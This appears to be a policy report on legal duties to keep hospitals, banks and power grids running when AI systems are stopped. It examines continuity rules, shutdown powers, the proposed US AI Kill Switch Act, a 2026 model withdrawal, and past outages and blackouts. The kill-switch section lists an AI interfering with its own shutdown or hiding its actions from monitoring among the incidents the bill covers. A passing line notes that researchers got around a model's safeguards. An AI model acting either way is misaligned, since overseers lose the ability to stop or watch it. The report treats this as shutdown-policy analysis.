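Many of the fallback procedures in grids, hospitals and markets stem from laws and industry standards. Some require an organisation to recover its computers, usually within a set time. Others require it to keep serving people by whatever means it has. After a power cut, the two requirements have much the same effect. But a recovery plan is of little use if a government has banned an AI or its supplier has withdrawn it, because the organisation cannot switch it back on.

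*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) concludes that neither continuity law nor AI law requires hospitals, banks and utilities to keep essential services running while their AI is interrupted. In a footnote, Perez makes the narrower claim that none of the American continuity rules cited there requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. The same is true of every rule in this table, including the European ones. The paper's broader conclusion is less secure, mainly because of British financial rules.

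| Rule | What the organisation must be able to do | How it could comply with no non-AI fallback |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (US health data) | Restore patient data and protect it in an emergency | The rule covers data, not diagnosis or treatment |
| NERC CIP-009 (North American grid) | Restore the computers that control the grid | Restore the same AI |
| FFIEC handbook (US banks) | Recover critical operations within the bank's own targets | Recover the same AI in time |
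| DORA (EU finance) | Keep critical functions going, leave a supplier without disruption | Switch to another supplier's AI |
| Impact tolerances (UK finance) | Keep disruption to important services within a limit | Start another AI before the limit |
| AI Act (EU) | Stop a high-risk AI system | Redundancy is optional |

### Recovery rules in the United States

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main American law on health data. Its contingency rule requires healthcare providers and insurers to plan for events, such as fires and system failures, that damage systems holding electronic patient data. They need a backup plan, a disaster recovery plan and an emergency-mode plan. The emergency-mode plan covers how to keep the data secure during the emergency, not how to keep treating patients. A hospital whose stroke software has been switched off has lost no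 patient data, so the rule may not apply.

A separate Medicare rule on emergency preparedness comes closer to requiring a fallback. Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must assess the hazards they face, plan which services they could provide in an emergency and hold regular exercises. A hospital could include the loss of its AI among those hazards, but the rule does not require it to.

For the grid, Perez cites two of NERC's cybersecurity standards. CIP-008 requires operators to have a plan for responding to cyber incidents, and CIP-009 requires them to have a plan for restoring control systems and to test it at least every 15 months. Both would help if an attacker corrupted an operator's AI, because staff could wipe the system and load a clean copy, but neither would help if the supplier cancelled the licence.

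NERC's EOP-008 standard and 30-minute assessment rule already require a grid operator to perform a few named functions with or without AI. They do not cover the quality of the operator's forecasts.

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), a body of American bank regulators, publishes a business continuity handbook. In it, the council expects a bank to work out which operations matter most and how soon each must recover. The handbook guides examiners and is not itself a law.

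### European rules on keeping financial services going

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, trading venues, clearing houses and most other financial firms since January 2025. It covers their computer systems in general and has no separate rules for AI. Firms must have continuity plans for their critical functions and test those plans every year.

DORA's rules on leaving a supplier are the most relevant to a loss of AI. A firm that buys a computer service for a critical function must be able to end the contract without disrupting its business, breaking other regulations or harming its clients. It must plan for the supplier failing and for the service getting worse, which would include silent degradation. The plan must identify alternatives at another supplier or within the firm.

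A bank that rents an AI model to screen payments for fraud could comply with DORA by choosing a second AI supplier and testing the move. That would not help if a government order covered both suppliers, or if both products relied on the same underlying model. DORA also requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period during which the old supplier continues the service, but a supplier under a government order might be unable to do so.

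British regulators focus on services rather than the computer systems behind them. The FCA and the Bank of England require banks, insurers and other major firms to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption the firm considers tolerable, including a time limit. Firms must then map the people, technology and suppliers behind each service and test whether they could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Since March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within it.

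For example, a bank might set a 24-hour limit for outgoing payments. If it loses its fraud-screening AI at 9 am on Monday, for whatever reason, it must be able to make payments again by 9 am on Tuesday, using a rules engine, human reviewers or another AI. In this case the British rules do impose the duty that Perez finds missing, provided that losing the AI counts as a severe but plausible event. After the withdrawal of two leading models in June 2026, a bank would find it hard to argue that such a loss doesn't count.

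The British rules still allow a weak fallback. The firm chooses both the limit and the scenarios, although supervisors can challenge them, and the service can stop completely until the limit is reached. As under DORA, a firm can also test only the loss of one supplier and rely on another supplier's AI.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply, software that scores people's credit or triages emergency patients, and AI in many medical devices. The Act exempts fraud detection from its credit-scoring category and does not list trading, so much of the AI in financial markets falls outside these duties.

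Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that the person overseeing it can "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state, which the Act does not define. For a grid battery, a safe state might mean sitting idle, and for software that sorts scans, it might mean sending every scan straight to a radiologist.

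Under Article 15, providers may make a system robust through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Perez points out that both the redundancy and the plans are optional. Article 26 requires an organisation to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or rights. A hospital could therefore be legally required to stop using its AI without being required by the same Act to have another way of doing the work.

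The original text of the Act applied these rules from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and, for regulated products, 2 August 2028. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models, the large models on which many other products are built, started in August 2026. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the postponed dates, the Commission could recall a model, and a hospital could lose a product built on it, more than a year before the rules on stop buttons take effect.

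### Other powers to stop AI

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to be able to stop it. Only three provide a way to stop a system while it is running: the EU AI Act, a Korean law on information technology and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. A hospital might argue that danger to its patients is good cause, but this is not written into the provision. Vietnamese agencies can order a temporary suspension after a serious incident. Vietnamese law gives existing systems in healthcare, education and finance 18 months to comply, and others 12. These grace periods postpone the new duties but do not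 require anyone to prepare a fallback.

None of the forty instruments fully explains when a stopped system may restart, so an organisation can't tell from the law whether its fallback has to last a day or a year.

Stop buttons also account for few of the recorded cases in which harmful AI was stopped. Perez had two language models classify reports in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and personally resolved many of their disagreements. Of 1,213 incidents, 241 involved a stop. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. The other 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system, the least common kind of stop in this record. An organisation that plans only for its own staff pressing a button has prepared only for this kind. The exact shares are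 uncertain because the two models initially agreed on whether and how a system was stopped in only about 80% of cases, and the database misses harms that nobody reported.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no general law on stopping a running AI. In June 2026, the American government used an export-control directive to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. It has not published the directive, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials considered what would happen to organisations using the models.

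The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives numbered H.R. 9917, would create a specific power. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that offer them to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security would require these companies to be able to:

- stop the AI from producing any output
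- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The Secretary could order any of these actions after a covered incident. Such incidents include unintended behaviour by the AI that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include an AI interfering with its own shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitoring system. A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

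When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move operations that depend on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. The section on emergency orders includes neither requirement. An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not expressly require the Secretary to weigh the harm that the shutdown itself might cause.

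The backup provision would also mainly bind the AI company. It could lead a supplier to keep last year's model ready for a hospital's software to use, but it would not require the hospital to keep enough radiologists. An older model from the same supplier would be a good fallback if the fault were in the newest version, but not if the order covered both models.

After an order, the AI company would have to tell users about it and how it might affect them, but only as soon and as far as practicable, so the notice could arrive after the AI had stopped. Only the company could appeal. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. If the Secretary did not reply, the request would be refused. The AI would stay off in the meantime. A hospital or utility preparing for such an order should therefore plan for at least a week without the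 AI, and longer if the case went to court.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, introduced the House bill on 23 July 2026 with one Republican cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. According to Perez, the bill was with a subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure in early October. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Lieu's office says the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own computers. If it passed in that form, a utility that lost access to a rented model could fall back on an open-weight one.

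California considered the same trade-off earlier in S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a full shutdown of training, the model and any versions of it under their control. A developer shutting down a model would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Unlike the House bill, S.B. 1047 applied this duty to the shutdown decision itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

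### Proposals for a minimum service

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities owe the people they serve a duty to keep essential services running when AI is interrupted. Regulators in each sector would set a minimum level, below normal service, such as enough capacity to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. The authority that can order AI to stop would also need a plan to keep working, in case it depended on the systems it was stopping.

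A hospital regulator might, for instance, require a radiologist to read every suspected stroke scan within 30 minutes with all AI off, but let routine scans wait. Unlike under the British financial rules, the regulator would choose the level instead of the firm, and the minimum would apply from the start of the interruption instead of after a time limit. Perez does not suggest a level for any sector or estimate the cost.

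Several of Perez's other proposals would make fallback easier. AI-controlled equipment would have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use to stop it safely. The law would require a delay before some hard-to-reverse actions so that a person could intervene, for example by holding a transfer before settlement. Institutions would keep offline copies of essential records that the AI could not alter, and would test whether the records could be restored from them.

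Perez also wants governments to be able to order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt a dangerous AI. An order could affect many organisations unconnected to the danger, so each order would have to identify the activity it was stopping, limit disruption to other users, expire after a short period unless renewed, and state the conditions for restarting. The last two requirements would give a control room or hospital some idea of how long its fallback had to last.

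The Carnegie study by Pendleton and colleagues, published in December 2026, treats the loss of AI as part of a wider problem of resilience. It is addressed to governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies, and proposes managing AI in critical infrastructure with established practices for reducing the risks of new technology. Its main argument is that organisations should adopt resilience measures now, because changing course will cost much more once they have built their operations around AI. Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since, and the study warns that organisations are repeating this pattern with AI.

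*Proving Human Fallback Before AI Runs the System*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for testing the human fallback before handing a system over to AI. Testing at that stage would suit closed-loop AI particularly well, because the people who have been doing the work are still there to take the test. A rule that applied only after deployment might come too late to retain them.

### The case against new duties

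Cost is the most common objection to continuity rules. In January 2025 the US health department proposed stricter security rules under HIPAA, including a 72-hour deadline for restoring certain systems. It estimated that the rules would cost about $9 billion in the first year. The College of Healthcare Information Management Executives and other industry groups asked the government to withdraw the proposal, partly because of the expense. Most of the money would have gone to cybersecurity, so the estimate can't be used to price an AI fallback, but it does suggest that small hospitals would resist an unfunded duty.

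Pendleton and colleagues think that current investment in AI is large enough to pay for resilience. This is plausible for AI companies and the biggest banks, but less so for a rural hospital that rents one image-reading tool, because the investment goes to the tool's supplier while the hospital pays for the extra radiologist.

Others argue that new duties would duplicate existing ones. The FCA has said it does not plan extra regulations for AI because its existing framework already covers the risks. Its impact tolerances support this view because they apply however a firm loses a service. The House of Commons Treasury Committee disagreed in January 2026, criticising British regulators for waiting to see what happens and calling for stress tests specific to AI. Regulators could add such tests under the existing rules by telling firms to include the loss of all their AI among their scenarios.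 The duplication argument is weaker for American hospitals because neither HIPAA nor the Medicare rule sets a level of service that must continue.

Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 because it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. The same criticism applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, whose thresholds depend on computing cost and revenue. That bill could cover a large model that drafts marketing emails but not a small one that controls switches on a power line. The criticism is an argument against regulating models by size, not against sector rules like those Perez proposes.

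Businesses may also object to shutdown powers because a shutdown could disrupt their own operations. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported that the bill raised concerns about continuity for companies that use the models. A firm with this concern could oppose the bill or support a requirement for notice and a working backup.

A fallback duty could also make a service less safe on ordinary days. Keeping an old system ready does little harm, but staff stay in practice only by using it, and the patients or customers they practise on may get a worse service. If AI finds brain bleeds hours sooner, as it did in one hospital, practising without it on live cases could delay treatment. Perez accepts a similar point about the proposed delays on irreversible actions, and would allow exceptions where waiting is dangerous. A hospital can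 avoid most of the harm by practising on old scans with known answers, or by letting the AI check each scan after the radiologist has read it. A grid operator can use a simulator. The remaining burden is mainly staff time, which a regulator would have to weigh when setting the minimum.

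## Cases in which an AI service was withdrawn or failed

In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide. This is the closest any government has come to switching off AI for everyone. Fable 5 was available to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to find and fix weaknesses in software.

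### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

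The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same things and that the flaw did not justify a recall. The two sides settled the matter within three weeks (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The order arrives and Anthropic disables both |
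| 26 June | The government lets certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services, with access through cloud companies to follow |

Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to Outlook Business. At least some users kept access for longer. Willison (2026), a software developer whose script tried the model about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. Willison had seen the announcement by 9:01 pm, at least 58 minutes before losing access, but a customer who had already gone home for the weekend would have had no warning.

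After the cut-off, Willison's requests for Fable 5 returned an error with advice to use Opus 4.8 instead, but the system did not reroute them automatically. A chatbot user could choose another model, but a company whose software requested Fable 5 by name had to change the name unless its programmers had already included a fallback. The change was probably easy for many companies. Since its launch, Fable 5 had passed requests on some sensitive subjects to Opus 4.8, so some customers' software had already handled answers from the older model.

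Replacing a withdrawn model involves more than changing its name in the code. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to find every internal tool that might call the models, including any that automatically adopt a supplier's latest model. It also advised them to check whether a substitute needed its own validation or a regulatory review before sending work to it. For a hospital or a bank, validation and review could take much longer than the code change.

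Fable 5 also behaved differently after its 19-day suspension. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) warned companies that Anthropic's new, stricter filter would mistakenly block harmless programming requests more often than before and send them to Opus 4.8. An organisation that had tested the first version would have to test the model again before relying on it.

How long an organisation waited depended partly on where it was. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the 26 June letter, whose trusted partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners on 30 June. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was invited to join the programme but then learned that it would not get in. Meanwhile, Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg,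 reported that Cisco and the industrial control security company Dragos kept access to an earlier version, Mythos Preview.

### Effects on hospitals, banks and utilities

Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, wrote on X that "British hospitals were piloting it. Not any more." The post, quoted in Willing (2026), *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, names no hospital, and no hospital appears to have confirmed the claim. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reported Carns as saying that hospitals had been using the model, which is a stronger claim than the post makes. Even if Carns was right, a pilot of the public version could have been at most three days old, so staff would still have known how they did the work the week before.

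There is similarly little evidence from banks. JPMorganChase was one of the companies testing Mythos, but American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* reports no disruption there or at any other named bank. A bank or utility that used Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its software would have lost some of its protection against hackers, but could still have processed payments or dispatched power plants. Nadia Kadhim of Aithos, a European research non-profit, told Willing that the restriction could have far-reaching consequences for hospitals, energy providers and banks, but she was warning about dependence on American suppliers, not reporting damage. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

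The withdrawal therefore tested how quickly users could change models far more than whether people could take over from AI. In Shelby's terms, most uses of Fable 5 were substitutable, because Opus 4.8 and other companies' models stayed on sale. No one had had time to dismantle an older system or cut the staff who used to do the work, either. Removing a model that a radiology department had used for two years, along with every similar model, would be a much harder test. Substitutes could also become scarce, as a delay in June hinted. Perez notes that OpenAI postponed the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, although its existing models remained available.

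### Share trading during ChatGPT outages

Researchers have learned more about working without AI from short ChatGPT outages. The outages start at times unrelated to the stock market, so if trading changes during one, the loss of ChatGPT is the likely reason.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, examined eight major ChatGPT outages that occurred during American trading hours between February and August 2023 and lasted from 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume fell significantly, but two articles from the researchers' university give different figures. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* puts the fall at about 10% of average volume, and Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* puts it at about 6%. Either figure is surprisingly large for a product less than a year old, and with only eight outages, unusual trading on a few days could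 have strongly influenced the result.

Trading volume dropped about half an hour after ChatGPT failed, whereas it would have dropped at once if ChatGPT had been placing the orders. The drop was larger for companies that had just published news, and for those whose shares belonged largely to institutions that trade frequently. Investors were apparently using ChatGPT to digest information, and when it failed, some traded less instead of reading the documents themselves at the same speed.

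*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines trading by small private investors during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. For each share, the study compares every five-minute interval of an outage with the same interval on the previous five trading days. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%, or about four trades out of an average of 65 per interval. The result held when the study excluded days with company news or major economic announcements.

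Trading conditions improved slightly during these outages, with the gap between quoted buying and selling prices narrowing by 2.5% and short-term volatility falling by 9%. He's explanation is that ChatGPT gives many people similar answers, so they tend to buy or sell together and to overreact. WashU Olin Business School's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) offers some support for the first part of this explanation. Private investors' trades began to line up with its measure of AI sentiment (how positive or negative an AI's assessment is) almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and this alignment fell away during outages.

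Other results suggest that losing AI does more harm. Cheng and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted trading helps share prices reflect companies' real condition in the long run. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds signs that prices took longer to absorb new information while ChatGPT was down. Both sets of findings could be right, since a market with less AI might be calmer and also slower to react to news.

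None of these studies followed individual accounts, so nobody knows whether the missing trades were cancelled or postponed, or how many investors turned to a rival chatbot. Lee quotes Cheng as saying that large institutions usually have several AI tools, which makes fears of a market shutdown after one failure "unwarranted". The studies concern people who asked ChatGPT for help and then traded, so they are of little use for predicting what would happen if market makers lost their pricing models, because then the orders themselves would stop.

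### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI blocked the service in the country for about four weeks. Because the ban was sudden and applied only in Italy, researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) made this comparison among programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It tracked users in Italy, Austria and France from 27 March to 11 April and mainly counted releases, the finished versions of software that programmers publish. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) then separated programmers by experience. The ban had no systematic effect on experienced programmers' overall output, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing errors. Less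 experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to post any work in the two business days after the ban.

Losing ChatGPT may have made beginners more active because they had been using it for tasks beyond its ability. The 2024 paper cites an experiment in which people who did this took longer to finish. Activity is also a crude measure, because it includes bad code as well as good.

The Italian results are encouraging about short interruptions but are weak evidence about hospitals or control rooms, because a nurse with a patient in front of her cannot put off a difficult task until next week as a programmer can. Some of the people in the study had probably not lost ChatGPT at all, since Italians could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The service had also been public for only four months, so programmers in 2023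 had learned their trade without it, which will not be true of everyone who loses an AI tool in 2030.

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied the same ban by comparing the share prices of companies with more and less exposure to generative AI. They used this comparison because they could not estimate how the whole Italian market would have moved without the ban. However, share prices reflect what investors expect a ban to cost, and a company's price can fall while its services run normally.

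### When several AI services fail together

Ordinary outages of AI services are common. On 11 May 2026, errors affected both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and users had trouble uploading files. The Asia Business Daily's *How Many Times This Year?* counted this as ChatGPT's third disruption of the year and described outages of Anthropic's Claude as frequent. A company that used Codex to write software and ChatGPT to check it would have had problems with both that morning.

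Buying a second AI tool from a different company helps only if the two companies do not share a weak point. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users at the same time. The AI models were still working, but an oversized configuration file had crashed the Cloudflare software that connected users to them. Cloudflare took about three hours to restore most traffic. An organisation with Claude as its backup for ChatGPT could have lost both, along with other websites its staff needed. Software on the organisation's own computers would have been unaffected if it didn't need an outside connection.

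A plan for switching suppliers should therefore include a test of the whole route to the second model. The organisation can block its first supplier at the firewall for an hour and see whether work moves to the second. This would reveal an expired password or an untested prompt, but not a network company that both suppliers rely on. To find that kind of shared dependency, the organisation has to ask both suppliers which outside services they use.

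### Organisations that switched off their own tools

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital deactivated an AI program that predicted which patients were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients, and the program was raising too many false alarms. Doctors and nurses still had the temperatures, blood pressures and laboratory results they had previously used to recognise sepsis.

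The Michigan staff noticed the problem because the alarms were a nuisance, but other errors are easier to miss. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI tool in Britain produced a false diagnosis for a patient, and that the practice apparently failed to correct the errors before they entered the patient's record. The rules for this type of tool required a clinician to review its output first. A practice that switches off such a tool also has to search its records for existing mistakes, because doctors will continue to read those records.

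In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice assistant. The staff's union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank admitted that it had misjudged the need for the jobs and offered to let the staff stay. It could do this easily because only a few weeks had passed, whereas a year later it would have had to recruit and train replacements.

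Governments can also tell users to stop using an AI service. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using any Anthropic model, after a dispute over the terms on which the military could use them (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Agencies could still use other companies' AI, so for them too the most obvious fallback was a different supplier.

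## Grid control failures and how operators coped

Control rooms have lost the use of their ordinary computers hundreds of times, and investigators have studied the worst cases in detail. None of these cases involved a loss of AI, and operators usually lost more than they would in an AI shutdown.

### How often control rooms lose their computers

Between 2019 and 2023, North American organisations reported 263 outages of SCADA or EMS functions that lasted at least 30 minutes, according to an analysis in NERC's *Agenda Reliability and Security Technical Committee* (2024). The outages lasted 73 minutes on average, and none led to the loss of a power plant, a transmission line or any customer's supply.

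| What failed | Outages | Most common cause | What operators could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All monitoring or control | 140 | Communications (49) | Telephones, crews, neighbours' screens |
| State estimation or contingency analysis | 89 | Software (49) | SCADA measurements, remote switching, offline studies |
| Links to substation equipment | 25 | Communications (11) | Crews at the affected sites |
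| Data links between control centres | 6 | Communications (5) | Their own measurements, telephone |
| Automatic generation control | 3 | Maintenance (2) | Telephone calls to power plants |

Losing an advisory AI tool would be less serious than any of these failures, even the loss of state estimation or contingency analysis, because those programs keep running when only the AI is off.

Operators coped partly by taking fewer risks. They postponed planned switching, sent crews to substations and asked neighbouring control rooms to watch the lines both could see. Many organisations also keep a support team on site around the clock, which often repairs the analysis software within 30 minutes of a failure.

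The record is reassuring only about short outages. All 263 total 320 hours, or about 13 days, and probably few of those hours coincided with a heat wave or a major storm. The count is incomplete because NERC's reporting rule has covered only a complete loss of monitoring or control since April 2019. The *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* from WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, lists three losses of monitoring or control in that quarter.

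Many outages start with badly planned work. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) covers 220 outages with a median length of about an hour. Management or organisation was the root cause in about half of the outages where analysts could identify one. In one case, network staff working from home interrupted a control room's SCADA connection during maintenance. They didn't notice because they had briefly lost their own remote connection too, and nobody from the control room was on their call to tell them.

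The backup centres that NERC requires can share a fault with the main centre. In an incident NERC described in 2025, several organisations lost monitoring and control because communication between control centres failed, according to Control Global's *Why won’t NERC identify control system incidents as being cyber-related?*. The lessons in PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025) include keeping operations staff at the backup centre during routine work and protecting against "split-brain" faults, in which two sites lose contact and each acts as the main one.

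### Ohio, August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. A US-Canadian task force found that it began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines and its operators had lost track of the state of the grid.

Shortly after 2:14 pm, the program that sounded FirstEnergy's alarms stopped working without warning. SCADA measurements still arrived, and operators could still open and close breakers. But they relied on alarms to show them which of thousands of readings had changed, and they took the silence to mean that nothing had. Two servers failed within the next 40 minutes, and some screens then took almost a minute to refresh. Computer staff restarted the servers at 3:08 pm, but the alarms still did not work, and the staff did not ask the operators about them.

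People outside the control room noticed problems first. At 2:32 pm a neighbouring utility telephoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had seen no alarm and found no sign of it. Between 3:05 and 3:42 pm, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rated load. More calls came from power plants and other control rooms, but FirstEnergy's operators did not realise until about 3:45 pm that their own computers were at fault. Just before 4:06 pm another major line disconnected, and the failure spread across the region within minutes.

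FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, now called MISO, could not make up for the missing alarms because its state estimator had given no reliable results for much of the afternoon. The estimator's model did not include a line outage in another utility's area. An analyst corrected the error but forgot to turn the estimator's automatic runs back on. After a colleague noticed, a second missing outage kept the estimator from finding a solution. MISO had it fully working again at 4:04 pm, two minutes before the cascade.

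The operators would have had enough time to act if they had known what was happening. An hour passed between the first of the three line failures and the cascade. The task force concluded that disconnecting about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the wider blackout.

FirstEnergy at first lost only its alarm program, which was closer in scale to losing an AI tool that sorts alarms than to losing SCADA. If a supplier or government announced that it was switching off such a tool, operators would know to check the displays themselves. It would be more dangerous if the tool kept running but stopped passing on important alarms, which could leave operators in much the same position as those in Ohio.

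NERC's standards now require a separate program to check that the alarm system is working. However, NERC's analysis of the 2018–2020 outages lists undetectable errors as a contributing cause 36 times, often because no alarm existed for the fault. NERC warns that operators may then make decisions using old data. A control room could monitor an AI alarm tool by sending it a test alarm every few minutes.

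### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over control computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened breakers remotely. Up to 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, the attackers disconnected 30 substations for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's security centre, and SANS, a cybersecurity training institute.

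The attackers also damaged the equipment that operators would have used to reverse the switching. They erased workstations and corrupted the software in the converters that carried commands to substations. According to slides from PERA, an industrial engineering website, the attackers also flooded a telephone system with calls so that customers could not report the outage.

Engineers and support staff travelled to each affected substation, switched it to manual operation and closed the breakers by hand. If each visit took an hour, including the drive, ten crews could have covered Kyivoblenergo's 30 substations in three hours.

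Crews restored power before anyone had repaired the computers because they could operate the breakers by hand. A utility whose breakers accepted only network commands would have had to wait for new converters. Operators remained constrained for a substantial period after the power returned, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack*. More than two months after the attack, *Wired* reported that the attackers had disabled devices at 16 substations and that workers there still had to operate the breakers by hand.

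The Ukrainian companies lost far more than they would have in an AI shutdown, but their manual work was fairly simple. The national high-voltage grid kept running, so crews could reconnect customers to a live supply without having to balance generation against demand. E-ISAC rated the effect on the power system as low. The case is good evidence that people can switch a local network by hand for months, but it does not show that they can run a national grid that way.

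### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

When the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025, operators could still use their control rooms, but the failure was too fast for them to stop. The investigation described in *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E), found many interacting causes, including oscillations, poor voltage control, and generators that quickly disconnected or reduced their output. It was the first blackout in continental Europe in which rising voltage and disconnecting generators drove the collapse.

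Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. A power plant that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry, reported that most Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, which ties reactive power to output. For many years, Spain had required these plants to be able to control voltage but had not used that ability.

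A group of solar farms that absorbs reactive power at a fixed power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 megavars for each megawatt it produces. If its output falls by 500 MW, it absorbs about 100 megavars less, and the voltage rises. A plant that controlled voltage would respond by absorbing more reactive power.

The table combines times from the investigation, *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* and the trade publication Power Peak Digest.

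| Time | Event | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 pm | Power swings back and forth across the grid in two separate periods | Operators reduce exports and connect more lines |
| From 12:32:57 pm | Large power plants disconnect one after another | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:18–12:33:21 pm | Frequency falls below 48 Hz | Automatic relays disconnect customers |
| 12:33:21 pm | Alternating-current lines to France disconnect | Automatic protection |
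| 12:33:24 pm | The grid collapses | No time for anyone to act |
| 12:44 pm | First high-voltage line from France is live again | Operators |
| By 1:30 pm | Spanish hydroelectric plants begin starting without outside power | Plant staff and operators |
| 4:11 and 5:26 pm | First two Portuguese plants start this way | Plant staff and operators |
| 12:22 am | Portugal's transmission grid is fully back | Operators |
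| 4:00 am | Spain's transmission grid is fully back | Operators |

The collapse took 27 seconds from the first disconnection of a large plant. In that time, an operator would have had to notice the rising voltage, work out the cause and switch equipment across several provinces. The automatic defences also failed. They disconnected customers to correct a shortage of generation, but removing demand tends to raise voltage further.

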